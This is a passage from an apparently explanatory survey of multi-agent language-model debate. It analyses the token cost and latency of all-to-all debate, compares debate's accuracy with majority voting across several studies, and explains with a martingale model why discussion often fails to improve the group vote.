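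Training may have made the actor better at answering the questions even without a discussion. The extra gain from training the critic is better evidence that the discussion improved, because the critic does not give the final answer.

Developers can also train a model on the transcripts of earlier debates. Only 2% of the designs in Motger and colleagues' survey do this. The training saves computation when the model is used, because it doesn't have to repeat the debate or read a transcript, but it may also learn the mistakes and bad arguments in low-quality debates.

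## How much does all-to-all debate cost?

LLM-Debate uses all-to-all communication, in which every agent reads every other agent's latest answer in every round. The total amount the agents write grows in proportion to their number, but the total they read grows roughly with the square of that number. Most of the extra cost of a large debate therefore comes from reading.

### Counting messages and tokens

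Suppose *n* agents give opening answers and then debate for *T* rounds. (In Du and colleagues' usual "two-round" debate, *T* = 1.) In each debate round, each agent reads one message from each of the other *n* − 1 agents, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) readings per round and *T* · *n*(*n* − 1) over the whole debate. The agents write only *n*(*T* + 1) messages, including the opening answers.

With two debate rounds, three agents make 12 readings of each other's answers, five make 40 and ten make 180. Going from five agents to ten doubles the writing but multiplies the reading by 4.5.

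Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) prove the same result in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. They count each time an agent bases its answer on another agent's most recent message, and show that the total, *T* · *n*(*n* − 1), grows in proportion to *Tn*². This counts messages, not tokens or money. Their separate cost formula includes only the tokens that agents write.

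Suppose the question is *q* tokens long and each answer is *a* tokens long. The *n* agents read *nq* tokens in total before giving their opening answers. In each debate round, every agent reads the question again and all *n* answers from the previous round, including its own, so the group reads *n*(*q* + *na*) tokens. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) describes the same inputs for each agent in standard debate.

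### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, five agents each give a 300-token answer to a 100-token question, then answer again in each of two debate rounds. They read 500 tokens in total before their first answers. In each debate round, an agent reads the question, its own last answer and the other four agents' last answers, which is 100 + 300 + 4 × 300 = 1,600 tokens, so the group reads 8,000. Over the whole debate, the agents read 500 + 2 × 8,000 = 16,500 tokens and write 15 answers, or 4,500 tokens.

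| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 5 samples | 500 | 1,500 |
| Vote over 15 samples | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Debate, 5 agents | 16,500 | 4,500 |
| Debate, 10 agents | 63,000 | 9,000 |
| Debate, 10 agents, each reading 2 neighbours | 21,000 | 9,000 |

The vote over 15 samples is the fairer comparison for the five-agent debate, because both generate 15 answers. The debate still uses 11 times as much input. Having each of ten agents read only two neighbours' answers cuts the input by two-thirds, but this figure doesn't measure the effect on accuracy.

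The example assumes that agents reread only the latest answers. Du and colleagues' code keeps the whole conversation, which raises the number of tokens read to 24,000 for five agents and 93,000 for ten. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that when every agent rereads the full history, the total grows with the square of both the number of rounds and the number of agents.

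### Measured token use

Measurements agree well with this arithmetic. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared ten agents that each read the other nine with ten that revised their own answers alone. They used GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and less typical numbers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the debating agents read 15,812 tokens per problem and the isolated agents read 3,060. The two groups wrote nearly the same amount, 2,428 and 2,336 tokens respectively.

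These figures appear to cover only the third round. Each of the ten agents reads messages from the nine others, for 90 readings in total. The researchers cut the reasoning in each message to about 140 tokens, so debate should add about 12,600 tokens, close to the measured increase of 12,752. Uncut messages of about 240 tokens each would have added nearly 22,000. Across three models and two tests, debate used roughly two to three and a half times as many tokens as revising alone.

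Even a small debate can use more tokens than a larger vote. Yoa and colleagues compared a two-round debate among three agents with a vote over seven samples. On 500 problems from MATH, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 700 tokens per problem for a single answer, 5,200 for the vote and 11,800 for the debate. Across three mathematics tests and two models, debate used about 2.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens as the vote.

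### Prices, caching and hidden reasoning

A token count overstates the cost of reading, because providers usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens. Input is cheaper because a model can process a whole prompt at once but has to write its answer one token at a time. In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) considered output prices between one and four times the input price.

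The five-agent debate in the example costs 3.5 times as much as the vote over 15 samples if input and output tokens have the same price, and 1.8 times as much if output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens. Even at the second price ratio, the cost of reading keeps growing as agents are added, and it exceeds the cost of writing once the debate has six agents.

Caching can reduce the cost further. When a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse the stored results of processing that text, and often charges less for it. In LLM-Debate, the provider can reuse the earlier part of each agent's conversation because new text is added at the end, but different agents' conversations share only the text before their opening answers.

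A designer could instead start every agent's prompt with the same question and the same list of answers, in the same order. In the five-agent example, the system would then process only 3,100 of the 16,500 input tokens from scratch and reuse the other 13,400. The number of tokens processed from scratch would grow in proportion to the number of agents, while the number reused would still grow with the square of the number of agents, but at a lower price per token.

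Hidden reasoning changes the comparison more. Many current models write a long chain of thought, which other agents don't see, before they answer, and providers typically charge for it as output. Suppose each agent in the example writes 3,000 hidden tokens before every 300-token answer. The five agents now write 49,500 tokens in total but still read only 16,500. If output costs four times as much as input, reading makes up about 8% of the bill, so the debate costs only about 8% more than a vote over 15 samples. For such models, cost can depend much more on how often each agent reasons than on how many messages it reads.

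### Waiting for the other agents

Voting is also faster, because all the samples can run at the same time, while a debate round cannot start until the slowest agent has finished the previous one. If every answer takes ten seconds and there is enough hardware, a vote takes ten seconds and a debate with two rounds after the opening answers takes thirty.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports a smaller difference. The comparison used 23 small models and set debate, in which three agents each answered three times, against a vote over nine samples. The two methods generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate took 1.6 times as long and processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total. The slowdown was less than threefold, probably because running nine samples at once takes longer than running three.

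Debates in which agents speak one at a time are slower still. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *CortexDebate* that the duration of these debates increases in proportion to the number of agents, because each speaker waits for the previous one. LLM-Debate avoids this wait within a round because all agents can write their answers at once.

### When there is too much to read

Reading can also affect the quality of an agent's answer, because a model's context window limits how much text it can read and write in total. In Nguyen and colleagues' study of small windows, each message from another agent takes up about 320 tokens, the average GSM8K question 128, and fixed instructions 64. With a window of 2,000 tokens, an agent in a group of five has 528 tokens left to reason in, and an agent in a group of six has 208. Qwen2.5-7B's median solution to these problems is 264 tokens long, so adding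 a sixth agent leaves too little room for a typical solution.

Such small windows are artificial, and the problem largely disappears when there is plenty of room, but long debates can overflow larger windows too. Ferreira and colleagues found that transcripts from models with long reasoning overflowed without any visible error. Correcting this moved debate from 1.8 points behind the vote to level with it, so careless researchers can mistake the effect of lost text for a weakness of debate.

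Sun and colleagues argue that even when the text fits in the context window, agents get lost in long inputs and overlook useful information. With five agents working on MATH problems, the average input per agent was 6,398 tokens in all-to-all debate, 4,207 when agents read only their neighbours, and 1,278 for a vote. As evidence of harm, they point out that all-to-all methods did worse and gave less stable results on complex reasoning and long documents. But those tasks differ in more than input length, so length may not explain the results.

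Nguyen and colleagues tested one version of this explanation by moving the question from before the other agents' messages to after them. Accuracy changed by less than one point on average, which suggests that the agents did not usually lose track of the question. The test doesn't show whether they missed a good argument among several bad ones.

### The case that all-to-all debate is inefficient

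The case against all-to-all debate is that its cost grows fast, many of the messages repeat one another, and the same budget could go to independent samples instead.

If every agent reads every other agent's messages, and messages stay about the same length, the total amount of reading must grow quickly as agents are added. This growth hardly matters with only three agents. How much it raises the cost depends on prices, caching and hidden reasoning, and how much it adds to waiting time depends on the hardware.

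In all-to-all debate, the *n* − 1 other agents read each message, but whether the messages repeat one another is an empirical question, since five messages could contain five different ideas. *GoAgent* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) states that dense connections produce redundant messages and let irrelevant text build up, but it offers this as a reason for its own design rather than as a finding.

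Nguyen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by measuring how strongly errors correlate between copies of one model before any discussion. The correlation *ρ*, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the copies always fail together, ranged from about 0.34 to 0.80 across five models and four tests. By their formula, *n* copies are equivalent to *n* / (1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)) independent votes. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, *ρ* is about 0.35, so ten copies are equivalent to about 2.4 independent votes.

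Two agents that make the same error may still give different reasons, so shared errors don't prove that their messages are redundant. A more direct test is to remove some messages or agents and see whether accuracy falls. *HCP-MAD* (2026), which uses a debate between two different models, reports that adding more debaters gave similar accuracy but used many more tokens. That would happen if the extra messages were redundant or if discussion added little in the first place.

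The five-agent debate in the example uses 21,000 tokens, enough for 52 independent samples of 400 tokens each, or 26 if output costs four times as much as input. Only experiments can show whether a vote over those samples would be more accurate than the debate.

The extra samples may be worth less than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated too. With a correlation of 0.35, 15 samples are worth 2.5 independent votes and 52 are worth only 2.8. Using the tokens saved by not reading other agents' answers to collect more votes therefore adds little accuracy. It matters more whether an answer revised after reading other agents' reasoning is better than a fresh one. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, a vote over the same number of agents matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, although many of those settings used very small windows.

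## Is debate more accurate than a majority vote?

Debate is usually no more accurate than a majority vote when both methods get the same number of answers from the same models. In most direct comparisons since 2025, debate beat a single answer but tied with a vote or lost to it by a few points. Debate does best on tasks where different models notice different mistakes, or where agents can test an answer by running it.

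Doubts about debate began soon after the first experiments. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, credit Huang and colleagues (2023) with showing that language models are too weak at correcting themselves for debate to succeed. Smit and colleagues found that debate did not reliably beat other ways of combining several answers, though they focused on medical questions. In 2024, Qineng Wang and colleagues found that a single agent did about as well as a discussion if its prompt described the problem in enough detail. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, object that Wang's study used only three datasets and a single-agent method tailored to those detailed prompts.

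### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test compares debate with a majority vote over as many answers from the same model as the debating agents write in total. Even this test gives debate an advantage, because debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as the vote in experiments by Ferreira and colleagues. With the same number of tokens, the vote could have used about 30 samples instead of nine.

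A fair comparison also requires that the program extracting the final answer from each agent's text treat both methods alike. Choi and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K in two ways. With the extraction rules from Du and colleagues' work, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When every agent had to state its answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. The older rules had often marked correct answers as wrong, so some of the early wins for debate may have come from the scoring.

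It takes many questions to distinguish a small difference in accuracy from chance. Suppose that exactly one of the two methods is right on 10% of questions. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about √(0.1/*n*) for *n* questions, or 1.8 points for 300 questions. A 2-point lead would equal two standard errors with about 1,000 questions. Choi and colleagues used between 100 and 300 questions per benchmark.

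### Five debate systems on nine benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues ran the first broad comparison in early 2025. They tested five debate systems, including LLM-Debate and Liang and colleagues' design with opposed roles, on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They used four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and allowed each system about six model calls per question. No system did significantly better than a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

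With GPT-4o mini, majority vote beat LLM-Debate on six of the seven benchmarks where answers can be counted, with margins from 0.7 points on GSM8K to 7.4 points on MMLU. Debate led by 1.4 points on the seventh, the competition problems in MATH.

However, the agents in the vote were told to think step by step, while those in LLM-Debate were not. That instruction raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MMLU from 65.3% to 80.7% when the model answered once. LLM-Debate reached 74.7% without it, 9.4 points better than a single answer with a similarly plain prompt. Debate's scores rose when Zhang and colleagues added the instruction, so part of the vote's lead came from the prompt.

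### A vote taken before the discussion

Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the vote from the debate's opening answers. Five copies of a model each answered the question, and the most common answer counted as the vote. The same copies then revised their answers over two, three or five rounds of debate and voted again, so any difference came from the discussion. Debate used at least 15 answers per question, compared with 5 for the initial vote.

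They compared all-to-all debate with two other communication patterns. In sparse debate, each agent read only some of the others. In centralised debate, one agent collected the others' answers and wrote the updated one. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks, in percent:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote over five opening answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
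| All-to-all debate, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 73.8 / 71.1 / 70.5 | 69.3 / 67.9 / 67.6 |
| Sparse debate, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 73.3 / 72.2 / 71.6 | 69.9 / 67.9 / 67.5 |
| Centralised debate, 2 / 3 / 5 rounds | 65.5 / 66.1 / 66.7 | 60.9 / 60.5 / 56.7 |

The vote beat every version of debate with both models, and extra rounds usually made debate worse. Centralised debate was less accurate than a single answer. The averages hide large differences between benchmarks, though. The next table compares the vote with two-round all-to-all debate:

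| Benchmark (questions) | Qwen vote | Qwen debate | Llama vote | Llama debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (100) | 99.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| GSM8K (300) | 94.0 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Professional medicine (272) | 79.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| Formal logic (126) | 54.0 | 55.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues (300) | 80.3 | 80.3 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (300) | 83.0 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
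| HH-RLHF, choosing the better of two texts (300) | 48.7 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |

With Qwen, the vote's overall lead comes entirely from the two mathematics tests. On the other five benchmarks, debate averages 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. With Llama, the vote still leads on those five, by 66.1% to 64.7%.

With Qwen, most of debate's small wins over the majority vote could be due to chance. Debate answered 8 more questions correctly than the vote on CommonsenseQA and 3 more on professional medicine. On formal logic it answered 2 more, but another table in the paper gives a lower score for what appears to be the same debate, which would put it 2 behind. The HH-RLHF scores are weak evidence about either method, because guessing would get about 50%.

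On arithmetic, Qwen agents averaged 81.4% on their own and only 54.0% after one round of debate. This drop is odd and too large to be chance, but it may exaggerate the harm that discussion does. Choi and colleagues limited each message to 512 tokens, and an agent that discusses four other calculations may sometimes have run out of room before stating its answer.

The gap nearly disappeared with a larger model. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K, compared with 94.0% for two-round all-to-all debate, and 86.7% on HellaSwag, compared with 86.3%. With three GPT-4 agents on four benchmarks, the two methods scored within about 1 point of each other after one or two rounds of debate.

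When the agents had different personas, debate had mixed results compared with voting. On GSM8K, a team that included a mathematician, a lawyer and an economist scored 93.7% by voting and at most 89.0% after debate. On professional medicine, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 82.4% by voting and 84.2% after two rounds of all-to-all debate, a gain of 5 questions out of 272. Choi and colleagues also present a mathematical model in which discussion leaves an agent's expected accuracy unchanged.

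### The same number of answers

A majority vote is harder to beat when it uses as many answers as the debate. Ferreira and colleagues made this comparison with 23 small models. On average, debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. It scored within a point of the vote on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU, but did worse on CommonsenseQA, with 78.3% against the vote's 80.6%.

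Each model answered only 100 questions per test, but averaging over 23 models makes these comparisons more reliable than a single model's score. In a separate test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% for the opening vote to 87.2% after one exchange of answers, then stayed flat. Discussion corrected mistakes, but generating the same number of answers independently worked at least as well.

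Personas reduced accuracy in these experiments. Three almost identical personas lowered debate's score by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. More varied personas lowered scores slightly less. The personas were deliberately strange, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from a role suited to the questions, such as a doctor for medical ones.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that, with open models, debate beat a majority vote by a small margin on average, though its losses offset many of its wins.

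### Debate or a vote across different models

Zhang and colleagues proposed mixing models to remedy debate's weak results. Each agent's reply came at random from either GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B. LLM-Debate averaged 76.7% with the mix, compared with 74.3% using GPT-4o mini alone and 69.9% using Llama alone. They did not test a majority vote over the same mix, which might have gained just as much.

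Ferreira and colleagues compared three rounds of debate with a majority vote for 80 teams, each made up of three different models. The vote used nine answers from the same three models. Voting was more accurate on average, at 89.4% versus 88.4%, and the gap was nearly the same on a second set of questions. After a debate, teams of weaker models were sometimes more than 10 points more accurate than their best member, but in those cases voting improved on the best member by even more. Debate was clearly more accurate in only one setup, which used MMLU questions and five agents drawn from four models, with the weakest model used twice.

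A vote across models can also save computation. Chen, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?*, introduced ModelSwitch, which works as follows:

1. It divides a fixed number of samples equally among several models, usually ordered from strongest to weakest.
2. The first model uses its whole share. If all its answers agree, the system returns that answer and stops.
3. If they disagree, the next model uses its share, and so on.
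4. If no model before the last gives a unanimous answer, all the answers go into a weighted vote. A model's votes count for more if its own answers agree with one another and if it has done well on earlier questions.

Suppose one model answers A three times and B twice, a second answers B three times and A twice, and a third answers C five times. A simple count gives each answer five votes. If the models have equal records, the weighted vote picks C, because the third model gave the same answer every time.

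With two models and a limit of 16 samples, ModelSwitch used on average 34% fewer samples than the limit. On MathBench, a collection of mathematics questions, its accuracy rose from 72.7% with one sample to 79.7% with a limit of 16. The accuracy of a vote using only Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 72.7% to 75.3%.

The researchers then gave ModelSwitch and six debate-type systems 15 samples each. On MMLU-Pro, ModelSwitch scored 63.2%, ReConcile 49.6% and LLM-Debate 47.6%. ReConcile is the fairer comparison because it used the same three models as ModelSwitch, while LLM-Debate used only GPT-4o mini. ModelSwitch's weights also use information about past performance, so the result favours this kind of vote over ReConcile, but doesn't show that voting is better than debate in general.

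### Models that reason at length

A model trained to reason at length can explore several approaches and check its own work within one answer, which may leave less for a debate to add. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested this by giving a single agent and several multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens (those used for hidden reasoning). The questions required combining several facts, and the models included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

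In the debate design, two agents answered, criticised each other's answers and passed everything to a model that wrote the final answer. In the other design, several agents answered independently and a judge chose among their answers. Averaged over four models and two tests, with 1,000 thinking tokens, a single agent scored 41.8%, debate 38.8% and the judge's choice 33.3%. With 10,000 tokens, the scores were 42.6%, 42.0% and 42.0%. The comparison did not include a majority vote, so it does not show whether debate would beat one.

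On the harder test, with a limit of 5,000 tokens, the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 47.0% with debate, 43.4% with a judge choosing among answers and 41.9% alone. But Gemini models often used far fewer thinking tokens than the limit allowed, and splitting the work among several calls made them use more. Asking the single agent to analyse the question more thoroughly raised its score to 45.5%, which closed most of the gap with debate.

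Tran and Kiela argue on theoretical grounds that messages between agents cannot contain more information about the right answer than the full context the agents wrote them from. A single agent that used the whole context perfectly could therefore do at least as well as the group. Real models don't use context perfectly, and when the researchers replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, a team that worked in successive steps beat the single agent. They did not run this test on debate.

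Results from smaller models conflict on whether debate beats a single agent that reasons at length. Nguyen and colleagues found that debate did better when both generated the same number of tokens. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, one agent with ten times the usual output limit did about as well as debate with a fraction of the compute. Small models vary in how well they use longer reasoning, which may explain the conflict. Ferreira and colleagues, whose models included several trained for long reasoning, got their largest gains from long reasoning followed by a vote.

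Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. A test of the newest reasoning models would need to compare debate with an actual majority vote and include all the models' hidden reasoning in the compute used.

### When answers cannot be counted

A majority vote needs answers that can match exactly, and two summaries or biographies almost never do. Qian distinguishes open-ended tasks such as translation, where one answer can still be better than another, from questions of opinion that have no single correct answer. Accuracy makes sense only for the first kind, and even there researchers need a substitute for the vote.

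Choi and colleagues had Qwen agents summarise 30 news articles and measured how much their wording overlapped with human-written summaries. The best agent scored 27.6 out of 100 on its own, 26.9 after one round of debate and 28.3 after three. A second measure of overlap also barely changed. With so few articles, these differences are too small to favour either method. A summary can also be accurate without using the same words as the human-written one.

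Ferreira and colleagues tested the accuracy of biographies of 40 computer scientists. Three judge models compared each claim with a reference article, and the score was the share of checkable claims that the article supported. Single biographies scored 54.6%, biographies written after a debate scored 55.6%, and nine independent biographies pooled together scored 64.6%. Pooling itself contributed to the 9-point lead over debate, so a single biography given to a user would not necessarily be that much more accurate. The 1-point gap between debate and a single biography is easier to interpret and suggests that discussion added little.

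### Where debate has done better

Debate can be more accurate than a vote when the answer depends on details that one agent might overlook and another might point out. *MADIAVE* (2025) used GPT-4o to infer unstated features of products from their pictures and descriptions, with ten calls for each method. Debate scored 87.9%, the vote 86.7% and a single answer 85.7%. However, the paper also reports 86.8% for debate with two agents and five rounds, which also makes ten calls. If that is the same setup, debate's lead over the vote shrinks to 0.1 percentage points.

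Mixed models have a clearer advantage when the task is to find errors. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked two models whether a GPT-4 response contained a mistake. The system skipped the debate if the models' opening verdicts agreed. The researchers told the debaters to add missing evidence and concede good points instead of trying to win. A program checked that the debaters' quotations were exact, and a judge made the decision.

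With GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, this method had an F2 score of 86.3 out of 100. A vote over repeated answers from both models levelled off at about 82, even with 28 calls. The debate averaged 83.5 over ten further runs, so its real lead may be smaller. A higher F2 does not always mean better judgment, because the score penalises missed errors more than false alarms. If 60% of responses contained mistakes, a system that flagged every response would score 88. Debate in which the agents competed to persuade the judge averaged 62.1 over the ten runs.

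The strongest case for discussion comes from optimisation modelling, which turns a practical problem into equations that a program can solve. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026), two teams, one using GPT-4o and the other DeepSeek-V3, each wrote a mathematical model and ran it. They then read each other's work and results, and revised their own until their final values agreed or they reached the round limit. The system, called Agora-Opt, also gave the teams examples of problems it had solved before.

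In one problem, the teams had to find the cheapest mix of two brands of paint that met certain chemical requirements. The DeepSeek team allowed fractions of a can and got a cost of $68.06, while the GPT-4o team allowed only whole cans and got $78.00. After reading each other's work, the teams swapped positions, so they disagreed again in the second round. In the third, both used whole cans, the intended reading.

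Debate solved 70% of a set of difficult problems called OPT-Principled. When a judge instead chose between the two teams' original solutions, accuracy was 52% with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and 59% with a model trained to assess such solutions. On 34% of the problems, both teams were wrong at first, so a judge had no right answer to choose, but debate found one in 8 of every 34 such cases. When only one team was right at first, debate ended with the correct answer in 26 of every 30 cases, compared with 16 for DeepSeek-V3 and 23 for the trained model.

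Those counts imply that the GPT-4o team solved 42% of the problems before the debate, but Lin and colleagues elsewhere list its accuracy as 32%. The two figures may come from different runs, so the exact recovery rate is uncertain.

The recoveries show that a debate can reach an answer that was missing at the start, but they don't show that it beats a vote that uses the same number of tokens. More independent attempts might also have found the right answer, and a vote could have chosen it if it was common enough. The teams could also see the results of running their code, which might have helped each team fix its mistakes on its own. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to compare teams that debate, teams that revise alone, and a vote over fresh attempts by both models, with the same number of tokens for each.

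## Why can discussion leave accuracy unchanged or lower it?

During a discussion, agents can change wrong answers to right ones, but they can also change right answers to wrong ones. If these changes cancel out, the agents' average accuracy stays the same. The group's vote can still get worse, because agents that have read the same messages tend to make the same mistakes.

### Agents that only count answers

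Choi and colleagues, who found that a majority vote usually did as well as debate or better, explain this with a mathematical model. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and a debate runs as follows:

1. Each agent picks an answer at random, with a probability equal to that answer's share of its total weight. An agent with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one is right with probability 3/5.
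2. Each agent reads the answers of the agents it is connected to, along with its own. It adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it.
3. The agents answer again with their new weights, and so on for a set number of rounds. A majority vote over the last answers decides.

The weights define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of answer probabilities. Their total measures how firmly an agent holds its view. Weights of 3 and 2 give the same probabilities as weights of 300 and 200, but five more answers would hardly change the probabilities of an agent with the larger weights.

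Choi and colleagues prove two theorems about this model. One concerns a vote without discussion. Suppose *N* agents start with the same weights and independently choose among *K* possible answers. The right answer is the most likely, ahead of the next by a margin Δ. If *N* > *K*/Δ², the vote is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−*N*(Δ/√*K* − 1/√*N*)²). This bound approaches 1 as the number of agents grows, even if each agent is right less than half the time.

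The guarantee is weak for groups of ordinary size. If each agent has a 0.6 chance of choosing the right answer and a 0.4 chance of choosing the wrong one, the theorem applies only to groups of more than 50 agents, and it takes about 500 to guarantee a 0.99 chance that the majority is right. Choi and colleagues also give a version for any number of agents that are each right more than half the time. For five agents with a 0.6 chance of being right, it guarantees only a 0.095 chance that the majority is right, while the actual chance is 0.683.

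The other theorem states that during discussion, an agent's probability of being right is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. One example is a gambler's money in a series of fair bets, which may rise or fall but on average stays the same.

If every agent is right with probability 0.6, then on average 60% of the answers an agent reads are right. If the agent's weights are already split 60/40 between right and wrong answers, adding the answers it reads leaves the expected split unchanged.

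The theorem requires that an agent's probability of being right equal the average for the agents it reads, including itself. This condition always holds in all-to-all debate between agents that start with the same weights. It can fail if the agents form a line or a ring, because after one round they have read different answers. If the agents start with different beliefs, an individual agent's accuracy can move towards the group's. In all-to-all debate, the group's pooled belief is still a martingale if every agent has the same total weight.

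### Why the vote can get worse

In an invented example that is not from the paper, five agents each have a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one. If they vote before any discussion, at least three of the five are right with probability 0.683.

Now suppose the agents first read all five answers. If *k* of those answers are right, every agent has a weight of 3 + *k* on the right answer, out of a total of 10. The table gives each possible outcome.

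| Right opening answers | Probability | Each agent's new chance of being right | New vote's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.3 | 0.163 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.4 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 0.6 | 0.683 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 0.7 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.8 | 0.942 |

The agents' new chances of being right still average 0.6 when weighted by probability, as the theorem requires. But the vote's chance of being right falls to 0.667, and another round lowers it to 0.662. The opening vote works well because the agents err independently. After the exchange, the same bad luck affects all five agents, so their errors cancel out less often.

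The same effect can help a group that is usually wrong. If the starting weights are 2 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, an immediate vote is right with probability 0.317, and a vote after one round of debate is right with probability 0.333. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* says Choi and colleagues proved that debate cannot beat a majority vote in expectation. This summary is too strong, because their theorem concerns the average agent, not the vote.

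### Does the model describe real debates?

Because the agents in the model ignore reasons, the model cannot show that good reasons never persuade. An agent that read a correct proof would add 1 to its count for the proven answer, just as it would for a guess. The theorem therefore describes debates in which agents treat messages as votes, and only experiments can show whether language models do this.

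Choi and colleagues plotted their agents' average accuracy over five rounds of debate and described the lines as essentially flat, which fits some tests but not others. The table shows the average accuracy of their Qwen2.5-7B agents in percent, with a single agent for comparison.

| Benchmark | Single agent | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 54.0 | 49.4 |
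| GSM8K | 87.1 | 77.4 | 72.9 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Formal logic | 49.0 | 49.4 | 40.5 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 46.1 | 45.6 |

Accuracy barely changed on medicine, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, as the model predicts, but it fell by 9 points on formal logic between the first round and the fifth. The largest changes were on the two mathematics tests and came in the first exchange, which the plot omits because it starts after that round. Those drops may partly reflect the 512-token limit on each message, but a neutral random process would not produce them.

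They also tested the theorem more directly on formal logic by running the next round of a debate five times from the same starting answers. They used sparse debate, in which each agent reads only some of the other agents' answers. In all six comparisons, average accuracy after the next round was within 2.5 points of the accuracy before it. This supports the theorem for single rounds on one benchmark, although the theorem does not strictly apply to sparse debate.

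### Protecting right answers

If debate leaves accuracy unchanged because agents abandon right answers about as often as they find them, then keeping agents from abandoning right answers should raise accuracy. Choi and colleagues tested this with an "oracle" version, in which an agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds of all-to-all debate, the oracle version averaged 82.9% accuracy over the seven benchmarks, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate and 76.9% for a vote on the opening answers.

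The oracle requires the right answers, so nobody could use it in practice. It also counts lucky guesses as successes. On a question with two options, an agent that guessed at random six times would pick the right one at least once 98% of the time, and the oracle would then keep that answer. The 82.9% is therefore a generous upper limit on what better discussion could achieve.

Two practical versions use the majority answer in place of the correct one. In MAD-Conformist, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. In MAD-Follower, an agent adopts the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time and otherwise generates a new answer. After five rounds of all-to-all debate, MAD-Conformist averaged 75.2% accuracy and MAD-Follower averaged 75.8%.

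Both were more accurate than ordinary debate but did not beat the opening vote, and the same was true with fewer rounds and with sparse debate. About 90% of MAD-Follower's gain over ordinary debate after five rounds came from arithmetic and GSM8K, where ordinary debate had lowered accuracy the most. These changes seem to help mainly by making debate behave more like the vote.

### Better agents, worse votes

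Bertalanič and Fortuna provide the clearest experimental sign of the effect in the worked example. They compared ten agents that debated with ten that revised alone. Every agent answered once and then revised twice. The tests were GSM-Hard and a set of difficult MMLU subjects, including college physics and econometrics. The table gives final accuracy in percent for the average agent and for the group's vote.

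| Test and model | Average agent, alone | Average agent, debating | Vote, alone | Vote, debating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 58.8 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 36.9 | 41.0 | 39.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 37.3 | 14.4 | 48.3 | 20.7 |
| Hard MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 62.2 | 59.9 | 66.7 | 60.7 |
| Hard MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 42.4 | 43.8 | 47.7 | 45.0 |
| Hard MMLU, Ministral 3 8B | 63.5 | 59.0 | 65.3 | 62.0 |

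In three of the six comparisons, debate made the average agent more accurate but the vote less accurate. With Qwen on GSM-Hard, for example, voting raised accuracy by 7 points when the agents had worked alone, but by less than 3 points when they had debated. Debating agents made fewer independent mistakes for the vote to cancel out.

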